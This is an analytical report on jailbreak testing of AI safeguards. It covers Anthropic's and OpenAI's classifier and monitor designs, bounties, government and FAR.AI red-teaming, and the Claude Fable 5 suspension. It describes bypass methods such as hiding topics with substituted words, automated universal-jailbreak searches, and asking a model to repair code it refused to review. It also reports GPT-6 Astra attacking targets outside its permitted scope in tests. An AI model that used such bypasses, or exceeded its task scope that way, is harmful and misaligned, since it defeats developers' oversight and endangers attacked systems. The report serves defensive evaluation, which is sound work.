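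The first two rounds probably took place in two invitation-only bounties that Anthropic ran in 2025. The first, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It ended on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved its participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic doesn't explicitly link these bounties to the paper, but the models match those in the paper's first two rounds, and $25,000 is the lower end of the paper's range of maximum payments.

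Anthropic's public summary is hard to reconcile with these numbers at first sight. It says that the company ran a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers "in which one universal jailbreak was found". The 2024 bounty had found none, but the number does fit the public demonstration of February 2025. It can't describe the paper's first round, which found four. (The two were separate campaigns, since the demonstration had about 300,000 chat interactions and the paper's first round had 695,000 queries.)

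| Programme | What it tested | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Private bounty, 2024 | First prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | None |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | Classifiers for chemical weapons | One, and another that was borderline |
| First round in the 2026 paper | Separate input and output classifiers | Four |
| Second round | Exchange classifier | One |
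| Third round | Two-stage cascade | None in the bounty, but outside experts broke it |
| Fourth round | Probe, then probe and classifier | None |

Anthropic's own programmes had therefore recorded at least six universal jailbreaks by the time of the summary, which mentions only one. The summary is true if it refers only to the demonstration. But someone who read only that page would think that attackers had beaten the older design once. They would not learn that paid attackers had beaten it at least five times, or that a universal jailbreak had also beaten the exchange classifier.

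Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found other universal jailbreaks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute tested several versions of the classifiers before and after release. In response to one of the jailbreaks, Anthropic changed the structure of its safeguards, because fixing that single attack would have left the underlying weakness in place. The move to exchange classifiers would fit this description, though the company doesn't say which change it means. The testers also built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak step by step into an effective universal one.

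This sounds like the expert attack on the two-stage cascade. Cunningham and colleagues thank both institutes and FAR.AI for testing various versions, but they don't say who broke that system, so it may have been someone else.

The government testers had much more help than the bounty participants. Anthropic gave them versions of the models with no safeguards, details of the architecture, the list of forbidden requests and the classifiers' scores as they attacked. A tester can use the scores to see whether a failed attempt came close and adjust it, while a bounty participant may learn only that the system refused. A criminal wouldn't have this access, so the bounty is arguably the more realistic test of a lone attacker. But experts with automated tools broke the two-stage cascade even though bounty participants had found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues'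 results for the final system come from a bounty with about a third as many queries.

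## OpenAI's safeguards and tests by outside evaluators

OpenAI also runs a classifier that uses little computation on every conversation, and a more computationally intensive one on whatever the first flags. It described this design in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and run programs for the user. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's public report on the product's risks, the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied its strictest biological safeguards as a precaution.

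### A topic classifier and a reasoning monitor

OpenAI's first classifier uses little compute and only determines whether a conversation is about biology. It passes on both a student's question about cell division and a request for help growing a dangerous virus, but not a question about income tax. The conversations it passes on go to a model that uses more compute, which OpenAI calls a monitor. The monitor is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before it reaches a conclusion. It compares the answer with a written taxonomy of biological content to determine whether the user may see it.

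The most serious category in the taxonomy covers help with weapons that has almost no legitimate use, such as advice on evading DNA suppliers' checks. Another covers practical help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent, even for vaccine research. General scientific explanations fall into a low-risk category. The system checks the user's messages, the AI agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

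Anthropic's cascade looks for signs of harm from the start, while OpenAI's lightweight classifier looks only for a subject. An attacker who wants to avoid OpenAI's monitor therefore has to hide the topic as well as the intention, since even an innocent-sounding question about viruses is about viruses. The drawback is that the monitor has to read many harmless conversations about biology. Hiding the topic is still possible, as some successful attackers in Anthropic's public demonstration had replaced dangerous words with harmless ones.

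OpenAI reports each model's recall (the share of relevant cases it catches) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct). On data resembling real traffic, the topic classifier had 96% recall and about 74% precision, so roughly a quarter of what it passed on had nothing to do with biology. Those mistakes only waste computing, while the monitor's matter more because its flags block answers. OpenAI tested the monitor on deliberately hard examples, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version. It caught 84% of the harmful ones, and just over a third of its flags were wrong.

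If 1,000 harmful biology conversations were as hard to recognise as those examples, the topic classifier would pass about 960 to the monitor, which would catch about 804. The guarded model's own refusals would have to stop the other 196. On prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the model alone responded safely 88% of the time. These rates come from different test sets, so multiplying them gives only a rough estimate.

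OpenAI acknowledged that forbidden text might briefly appear outside the final answer, such as in the summary of the model's reasoning, even when the system then blocked the answer. It thought this text was unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm. Anthropic's first bounty had a similar weakness, since participants could receive 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### Checks that miss the same things

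OpenAI kept the two-tier structure for GPT-5.6, a family of three models (Sol, Terra and Luna) released in July 2026, and used it for cybersecurity as well. For Sol and Terra, the two more capable models, it added what its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls activation classifiers, which read the guarded model's internal activations, much as Anthropic's linear probe does. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the answer, then resumes the answer or ends it.

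OpenAI measured the whole system's recall on difficult examples drawn from real traffic, its own investigations and synthetic data. The last column below shows what the overall recall would be, by calculation, if the checks on prompts and answers failed independently.

| Subject | Recall on prompts | Recall on answers | Overall recall | Overall recall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
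| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

If "overall" means, as it seems to, that the system caught an example at either point, the system missed about four times as many examples in each subject as multiplying the two checks' error rates would predict. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the answer raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. This isn't very surprising, because both checks rely on the same classifiers and monitor.

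For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. This should help, but a disguise that fools the model could still fool the classifiers.

### Tests before the release of ChatGPT agent

Sixteen red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety attacked ChatGPT agent before its release. They made 110 submissions they considered unsafe and flagged another 69 for review, including 25 cases where the system wrongly refused a safe request. Of these 179 submissions, 16 scored above OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI says it either fixed the weakness or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but does not say how many submissions fell into each group.

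FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks attacking ChatGPT agent and found three weaknesses that got past some but not all of its layers of safeguards. It concluded that the product seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way, but warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. Forty hours is about one person's working week, so an attacker with more time might well have found a way past the remaining layers.

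OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent, with its safeguards in place, helped people without expertise in biosafety. Participants took hour-long quizzes on two biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. On one subject, the average score was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with ChatGPT agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so the results are decent evidence against a large improvement but don't rule out a modest one.

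### Bounties without published results

On the day it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI announced a bounty for breaking the agent's biological safeguards. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get answers to all ten biological and chemical questions from a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered almost the same terms, but the winning prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation.

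OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five questions and covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, the company's coding application. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the main prize.

| Model | Dates | Questions | Prize for a universal jailbreak | Hours reported | Outcome reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Testing from 29 July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | None | None |
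| GPT-5 | Testing from 16 September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | None | None |
| GPT-5.5 | Applications from 23 April 2026, testing until 27 July | 5 | $25,000, then $50,000 | None | None |
| GPT-5.6 | From July 2026, ongoing | Not given | $50,000 | None | None |

None of the bounty pages gives the number of participants, the hours they worked or whether anyone won. Participants sign nondisclosure agreements, which in the 2025 bounties covered every prompt, answer and finding. Readers therefore can't calculate a vulnerability discovery rate, though they can for Anthropic's later campaigns. It's also unclear why OpenAI raised the prize. Perhaps nobody had won, too few skilled people had applied, or OpenAI considered a jailbreak of a newer model more serious.

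The rule about moderation makes the task harder than in Anthropic's bounties, which only required getting the answers. It also limits the task to an especially dangerous kind of attack, since the developer has a better chance of later noticing a jailbreak that triggers moderation.

### Government testers in 2025

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, models with some protections removed and its internal policy on biological misuse, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It also let them read the monitor's reasoning and switched off the system that bans accounts. Anthropic had given government testers similar help in testing its classifiers.

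As in those tests, the access helped AISI find weaknesses quickly, but it makes the results a poor guide to how long a criminal would need. Each failed attempt by an ordinary attacker also adds to the evidence against their account.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system, which AISI found both by hand and with automated attacks. Other reports covered flaws in the product around the classifiers. In certain configurations, malicious content could enter or leave the system without triggering moderation, a problem that more classifier training would not have fixed.

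OpenAI changed the product's configuration, corrected how it enforced its policies and trained its classifiers further on particular weaknesses. It also used the universal jailbreaks as a test set for later versions of the monitor. In its July system card, OpenAI reports that four rounds of government testing produced seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and that it patched all seven. The testers had begun with an earlier model, so some weaknesses evidently carried over from one product to the next.

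By the end of this period, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Universal attacks on the full system now required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags while the testers were developing them. OpenAI argues that a real attacker who triggered so many flags would probably lose their account before the attack worked. It had sent two days of red-teaming traffic through its enforcement process, and reviewers had banned every active red-teamer. This is some evidence that its staff could act on flags, but the red-teamers were attacking openly, and the test doesn't show how the process would handle someone who spread attempts over many accounts.

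The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested ChatGPT agent. Its main reported finding was two software flaws, which it combined with an attack that hijacks an AI agent. Under some conditions, an attacker could have used this combination to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The finding provides little evidence about biological classifiers, but it is another case in which testers had to attack the whole product to find the problem.

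OpenAI adds that other testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns, which is comparable to Anthropic's first bounty. But in its account of the collaboration, OpenAI doesn't say how many attacks succeeded in those hours, so the total measures effort and provides almost no evidence about robustness.

### More time to break, but still breakable

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered models from several companies and is consistent with Davies's talk. Testers had found a way past every system, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse had risen from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

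That is an impressive increase, roughly fortyfold in six months, but seven hours is still only one working day for an expert. The comparison covers only two models in one subject that developers had worked hard to protect, so it doesn't show that safeguards in general were becoming forty times harder to break. Davies had found large differences between subjects within a single model. However, AISI's testers had probably become more skilled in the meantime, so the true improvement may be larger than fortyfold.

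In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, including Anthropic's classifiers, while triggering many flags.

### Universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity

The gains in biology did not carry over to cybersecurity. In its tests of GPT-5.5, AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

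OpenAI tested the safeguards for GPT-5.6 more intensively than those of any earlier release. Its automated searches for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia A100 chip. The company then measured how many tasks an attacker using the best jailbreak OpenAI had found could complete in CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity problems.

With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. The attack therefore barely reduced the model's abilities, unlike the attacks on science questions that Cunningham and colleagues studied. With the safeguards running, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it solved none using the same attack. OpenAI had already studied this attack in detail, so it would take new attacks to show how far the improvement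 extends.

OpenAI focuses on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity for reasons similar to those Sharma and colleagues give for weapons. Serious hacking with an AI agent takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and OpenAI argues that needing a separate jailbreak for each one would weaken the model's performance and make the attack exponentially harder. For example, an attacker with a 95% chance of getting past the safeguards at each exchange would have about a 0.6% chance of completing a hundred in a row. This assumes that one block ends the attack. An attacker who can rephrase a blocked message and try again has much better odds, at least until OpenAI closes the account.

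AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing on GPT-5.6 that OpenAI reports. The testers often developed them within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, and these did not seem to reduce its performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI tried to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before the launch, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

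The testers, a team of experts, could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels. They regularly did in hours what a very large automated search had done only partially. Their access probably explains some of the difference, and human skill at understanding why a defence fails perhaps explains some too. Four private red-teaming organisations had similar access for more than a month, and OpenAI says it addressed everything they found before launch.

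OpenAI estimated that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Some of the extra blocks must have affected security professionals, whose work can look much like an attacker's. OpenAI let users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. It also offered vetted researchers separate access with fewer restrictions, though some monitoring and blocks still applied.

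### Tests of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the level it calls Critical in cybersecurity. A Critical model can, with suitable tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

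This is a large improvement in the model's own refusals, which were weak enough in Sol that it relied heavily on the classifiers. The 91.5% figure may overstate the gain against new attacks. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and if the figure relies on similar material, Astra's developers already knew what to defend against. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats the claim that Astra resists jailbreaks better than Sol, citing internal and external testing.

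Neither announcement mentions a test of Astra's safeguards by AISI. The institute did publish a test of the model with the cyber classifiers switched off. It gave the models a security task with a limited set of permitted targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a simulated attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. These figures measure how often the models exceeded the scope of their task, so they can't be used to judge whether the classifiers would stop a person who deliberately asked for an attack.

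AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra, also without the protections in the public version. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The result gives some idea of what an attacker could gain from a universal jailbreak that left the model's abilities intact.

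### FAR.AI's leaderboard

AISI's tests of different models are hard to compare, because the testers' access, skills and time varied. For its AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same kind of search against four models. Timm and colleagues collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. They ran 1,000 random combinations against each model, then 500 guided by experts, and counted the attacks that met their 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

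| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

On the two weaker models, expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal, from about 6% of random attacks to 77% of guided ones on Grok, and from about 2% to 46% on Gemini. Guided attacks were also much more likely to succeed in three or more subjects. But breaking either model took no expertise, since random combinations of public techniques also worked.

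The cost estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so someone starting from nothing would spend more. For Fable 5 and Sol, $14,200 is a lower limit because the search never succeeded. The actual cost might be slightly higher or a hundred times higher. FAR.AI describes the figures as a rough measure of difficulty.

FAR.AI calls its test a floor because it checks only whether a model can withstand attacks that are public and that other developers already know how to stop. A failure is strong evidence that a model's safeguards are weak, but a pass is much weaker evidence that they are strong, because a capable attacker would also invent new techniques and adapt them to the model's responses. The first version of the standard deliberately excludes adaptive attacks, which are more complex and expensive.

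GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that a model can withstand a baseline test and still be vulnerable to a determined attack. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak in any subject, while AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round. The findings are compatible because AISI's testers had inside information and wrote their attacks for OpenAI's system, and OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks they reported before it released the model. Sol's safeguards are stronger than Grok's but can still be broken, and a buyer who saw only one set of results might miss this.

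FAR.AI also concludes from the differences between models that an attacker refused by one company can try another. Strong safeguards on Sol do little to prevent a particular harm if Grok or Gemini can give the same help. How much this matters depends on what the less protected models can do once they are jailbroken. FAR.AI measured whether the models complied with harmful requests, but not how useful their answers were. Some jailbreaks make a model much worse at science, so some of the 448 attacks on Grok may have produced answers that a novice could not use.

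The leaderboard also excludes narrow jailbreaks, so its totals would not include an attack that reliably unlocked one dangerous task. Claude Fable 5 therefore has a count of zero, although a dispute over narrow jailbreaks led to its temporary withdrawal in 2026.

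## Claude Fable 5 and the dispute over narrow jailbreaks

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, which had no classifiers against cybersecurity misuse, went to a small group of vetted organisations, mostly members of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for people who defend important software. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers meant to block access to the model's most dangerous abilities. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic and its critics still disagree about whether a narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model.

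### The safeguards at launch

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means using Claude's answers to train a competing model.

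The cybersecurity classifiers cover exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to another. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on offensive tasks, but nobody in those tests tried to evade them.

The biology and chemistry classifiers were much broader than Anthropic's earlier ones, which blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and its models could now do more real laboratory science. For example, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy better than specialised protein models did. A similar skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. At launch, Opus 4.8 therefore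 handled most questions about biology and chemistry.

Anthropic's early data showed that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a hand-off. That upper bound is about a hundred times the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported for their final system, but the two figures measure different things, because a session can contain many requests and someone whose request goes to Opus 4.8, the weaker model, still gets an answer. The average is also a poor guide to particular users, since a biologist would have been handed off on most work questions and a novelist perhaps never.

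### What testers had and had not found

An outside bug bounty on the cybersecurity classifiers produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Outside red-teaming organisations also found none that worked on long agentic tasks, although AISI made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none.

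Anthropic also tested Fable with an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task and could back up and retry whenever the system blocked it. Fable resisted better than earlier models. However, most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic claimed only that it had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex, realistic ones. This seems to imply that some attacks on the simple tasks worked.

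*Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (Davison, 2026) reprinted a statement in which Anthropic said that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total on red-teaming. Anthropic added that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aimed to make such jailbreaks hard to produce and to catch them quickly through monitoring, and it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to support that monitoring.

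Around the time of the launch, a researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable's safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic responded that the classifiers run separately from the model, so getting past the model's own refusals doesn't switch them off. The company also said that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

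In July, Timm and colleagues' automated search found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. A public claim that month to have a jailbreak that works on all the leading models remains unverified.

### The directive and the Amazon report

Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order was an export control, a legal limit on giving technology to foreigners, and it barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison's script, which messaged Fable every minute, stopped getting answers at 9:59 that evening.

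According to Anthropic, the government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. The company believed the order was based on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws.

The best outside description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked for an opinion but, she says, didn't pay. In her account, which Willison quotes, the researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new programs in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to repair it. Through several manual steps, the researchers then turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs.

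Anthropic's first statement mentioned only a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June, the company added that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. That code may be one of the test scripts Moussouris describes. A script that tests a fix usually has to trigger the original flaw, so it can also demonstrate an attack on unpatched software.

### Anthropic's case

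Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the flaws described in the report, and every model, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Defenders use these abilities every day. Anthropic said that if regulators withdrew every model with a bypass of this kind, all the leading developers would have to stop releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in statute.

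Moussouris went further and denied that there had been any bypass. In her view, Fable did what a good coding assistant should do when someone asks it to fix faulty code, and a developer can't remove that ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

### The government's case

The government said much less in public. When it lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to ensure alignment across the US Government and strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His remark gives no technical reason for imposing or lifting the controls. Willison also quotes an Axios article in which an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the dispute might end with a change of attitude at Anthropic, so that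 "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". The source's comment suggests that poor relations between the two sides played some part.

The case for caution is stronger than the one officials made. Fable and Mythos are the same model, and Anthropic itself thought the model's abilities posed a substantial risk without safeguards. A broad enough bypass would have given anyone with an account something close to Mythos. Within three days of launch, outsiders had found a bypass of unknown breadth, and AISI had made progress towards a universal one.

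Anthropic's comparison with weaker models also doesn't show whether the same technique would have led Fable to flaws that no other model could find. The researchers chose flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves, so it isn't surprising that other models could find them. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

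Even so, the order did not address this worry well. As written, it would have let any American keep using Fable, including a criminal who knew the technique. It also covered Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity classifiers to bypass. An export control makes more sense as a way to keep the model from foreign adversaries, or as the quickest legal tool available. The order hurt everyone who used the model, including the defenders Anthropic had most wanted to help.

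### How access returned

With the government's help, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, and that the answers it misses are not detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extremely strong. Two weeks earlier, the government had found the old safeguards inadequate.

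The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* calls this an 18-day standoff that ended with a single safety filter.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing for joint research. It presented these commitments as its own proposals and as extensions of existing work, so it is unclear whether the government had required any of them. It opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and began setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

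Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. It thought the technique posed little danger, so it accepted more false alarms mainly to get the model back.

### Why the boundary is harder to learn in cybersecurity

Classifiers for chemical weapons have a fairly clear target because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, so Sharma and colleagues could label such content as harmful regardless of who asked for it. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need many of the same things. Both have to find flaws in software, for example, whether to exploit them or to repair them. Anthropic therefore sorts cyber requests into four categories.

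| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by attacking it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
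| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, installing updates | Allow, with some false alarms |

The difficulty lies mostly in the two middle categories. Anthropic says legitimate high-risk work differs from crime in who is doing it and whether they have permission. Neither can be reliably determined from the text, because users can lie about both.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people send the same request to find the flaws in a program, and one of them plans an attack. The classifier has to give identical requests the same score, so it must either block the 999 innocent people along with the attacker or allow everyone. More training data wouldn't help, because nothing in the request distinguishes the attacker from the others.

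An exchange classifier wouldn't do much better, because the attacker and the defender would get the same list of flaws. A longer conversation sometimes reveals more, such as when the user starts attacking a company's network with stolen passwords, but a careful attacker can do that part elsewhere.

Information about users can reduce wrong refusals. If Anthropic could verify 950 of the 999 defenders and give them separate access, 49 defenders and one attacker would be left. Blocking those 50 would stop the attacker while wrongly refusing 49 defenders instead of 999. Anthropic and OpenAI both run access programmes for vetted users based on this reasoning.

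Anthropic's line between the two middle categories also depends on other companies' products. Fable is supposed to help find a flaw if other widely available models can find it, and to refuse if they can't. The correct label for a piece of code can therefore change when a competitor releases a better model, so a classifier may be out of date within months of being trained.

### Bypasses inside the safety margin

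Anthropic dealt with some of this uncertainty by giving Fable a larger safety margin than any earlier model. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets answers only to requests in that margin, or sometimes to slightly ambiguous ones. It says every jailbreak of Fable reported by the end of June was minor.

A larger margin therefore makes harmless bypasses more common. If a classifier blocks ordinary code reviews, anyone who gets one from the model has bypassed it. An official who hears only that someone has broken Fable's safeguards can't tell whether that person obtained a weapon or a routine bug fix.

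The exploit in the Amazon report is hard to classify as minor. In the categories Anthropic published after Fable's return, finding an easy flaw is low-risk, but writing exploits is high-risk, with no exception for easy ones. Anthropic's point that Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit is a good reason to think this one did little harm, but Fable still produced something its classifiers should have stopped.

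### What later models changed

Anthropic later relaxed several of these restrictions. In August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related hand-offs by about 85% in the company's tests, mainly on everyday health and education questions. Life sciences research questions still went to an Opus model.

According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5, a less expensive model, has a probe and a second-stage classifier much like those in the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The checks cover everything Opus 5 reads, including files, search results and connected tools. This gives the classifiers more context but probably also more chances for false alarms, since a security engineer's files may well describe attacks. Opus 5 may scan source code for flaws but hands requests for exploits to Opus 4.8. It hands off cyber requests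 less often than Fable 5 did.

With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic began to let the public version find software flaws too, which was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. This was now an advertised feature, less than three months after the suspension. Either finding flaws had never been very dangerous, as Anthropic had said all along, or other models had improved so much by September that it no longer gave attackers an advantage. Requests to write exploits, attack networks for testing, or look for flaws in compiled programs still went to an Opus model.

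Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect the cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session. It also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives. These are different measurements, and part of the reduction came from allowing a kind of request that the older safeguards had blocked on purpose. The figure therefore doesn't show how much better the classifiers became at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

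Anthropic tested the new safeguards itself, commissioned two outside organisations, and had Gray Swan run automated attacks. The company found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, and said the same was true of Fable 5 and Opus 5. This differs from its claim in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because a universal jailbreak that takes months of expert work to find might not count as critical. The announcement doesn't state how many hours or attempts the testing involved, so readers can't compare it with earlier campaigns.

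### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed the June dispute partly on the lack of an agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Its own draft scale came in July, and the Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers cyber jailbreaks, followed in November. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised people not to rely on the first version before then. Reviewers give a jailbreak 0 to 3 points on each of four factors. Tom's Hardware describes the lowest and highest scores for each factor.

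| Factor | 0 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Close to what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort |
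| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two factors measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Reviewers add severity and likelihood to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits the effect of the other scores, so a jailbreak that adds no capability can't rate highly, however easy it is to use.

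Suppose a narrow bypass gets a model to write exploits for one old photo-gallery program. The model is slightly faster than existing tools that can attack the program. The technique is on a public forum and usually works after a few tries. Suppose also that a universal jailbreak unlocks everything from finding flaws to writing malware. A research team spent months and a lot of computing power developing it, has kept it secret, and still needs an expert to guide most sessions. Both examples are invented, and the scores between 0 and 3 are a matter of judgement.

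| Jailbreak | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Severity | Likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, public | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Universal, secret | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Universal, after someone publishes an easy tool for it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

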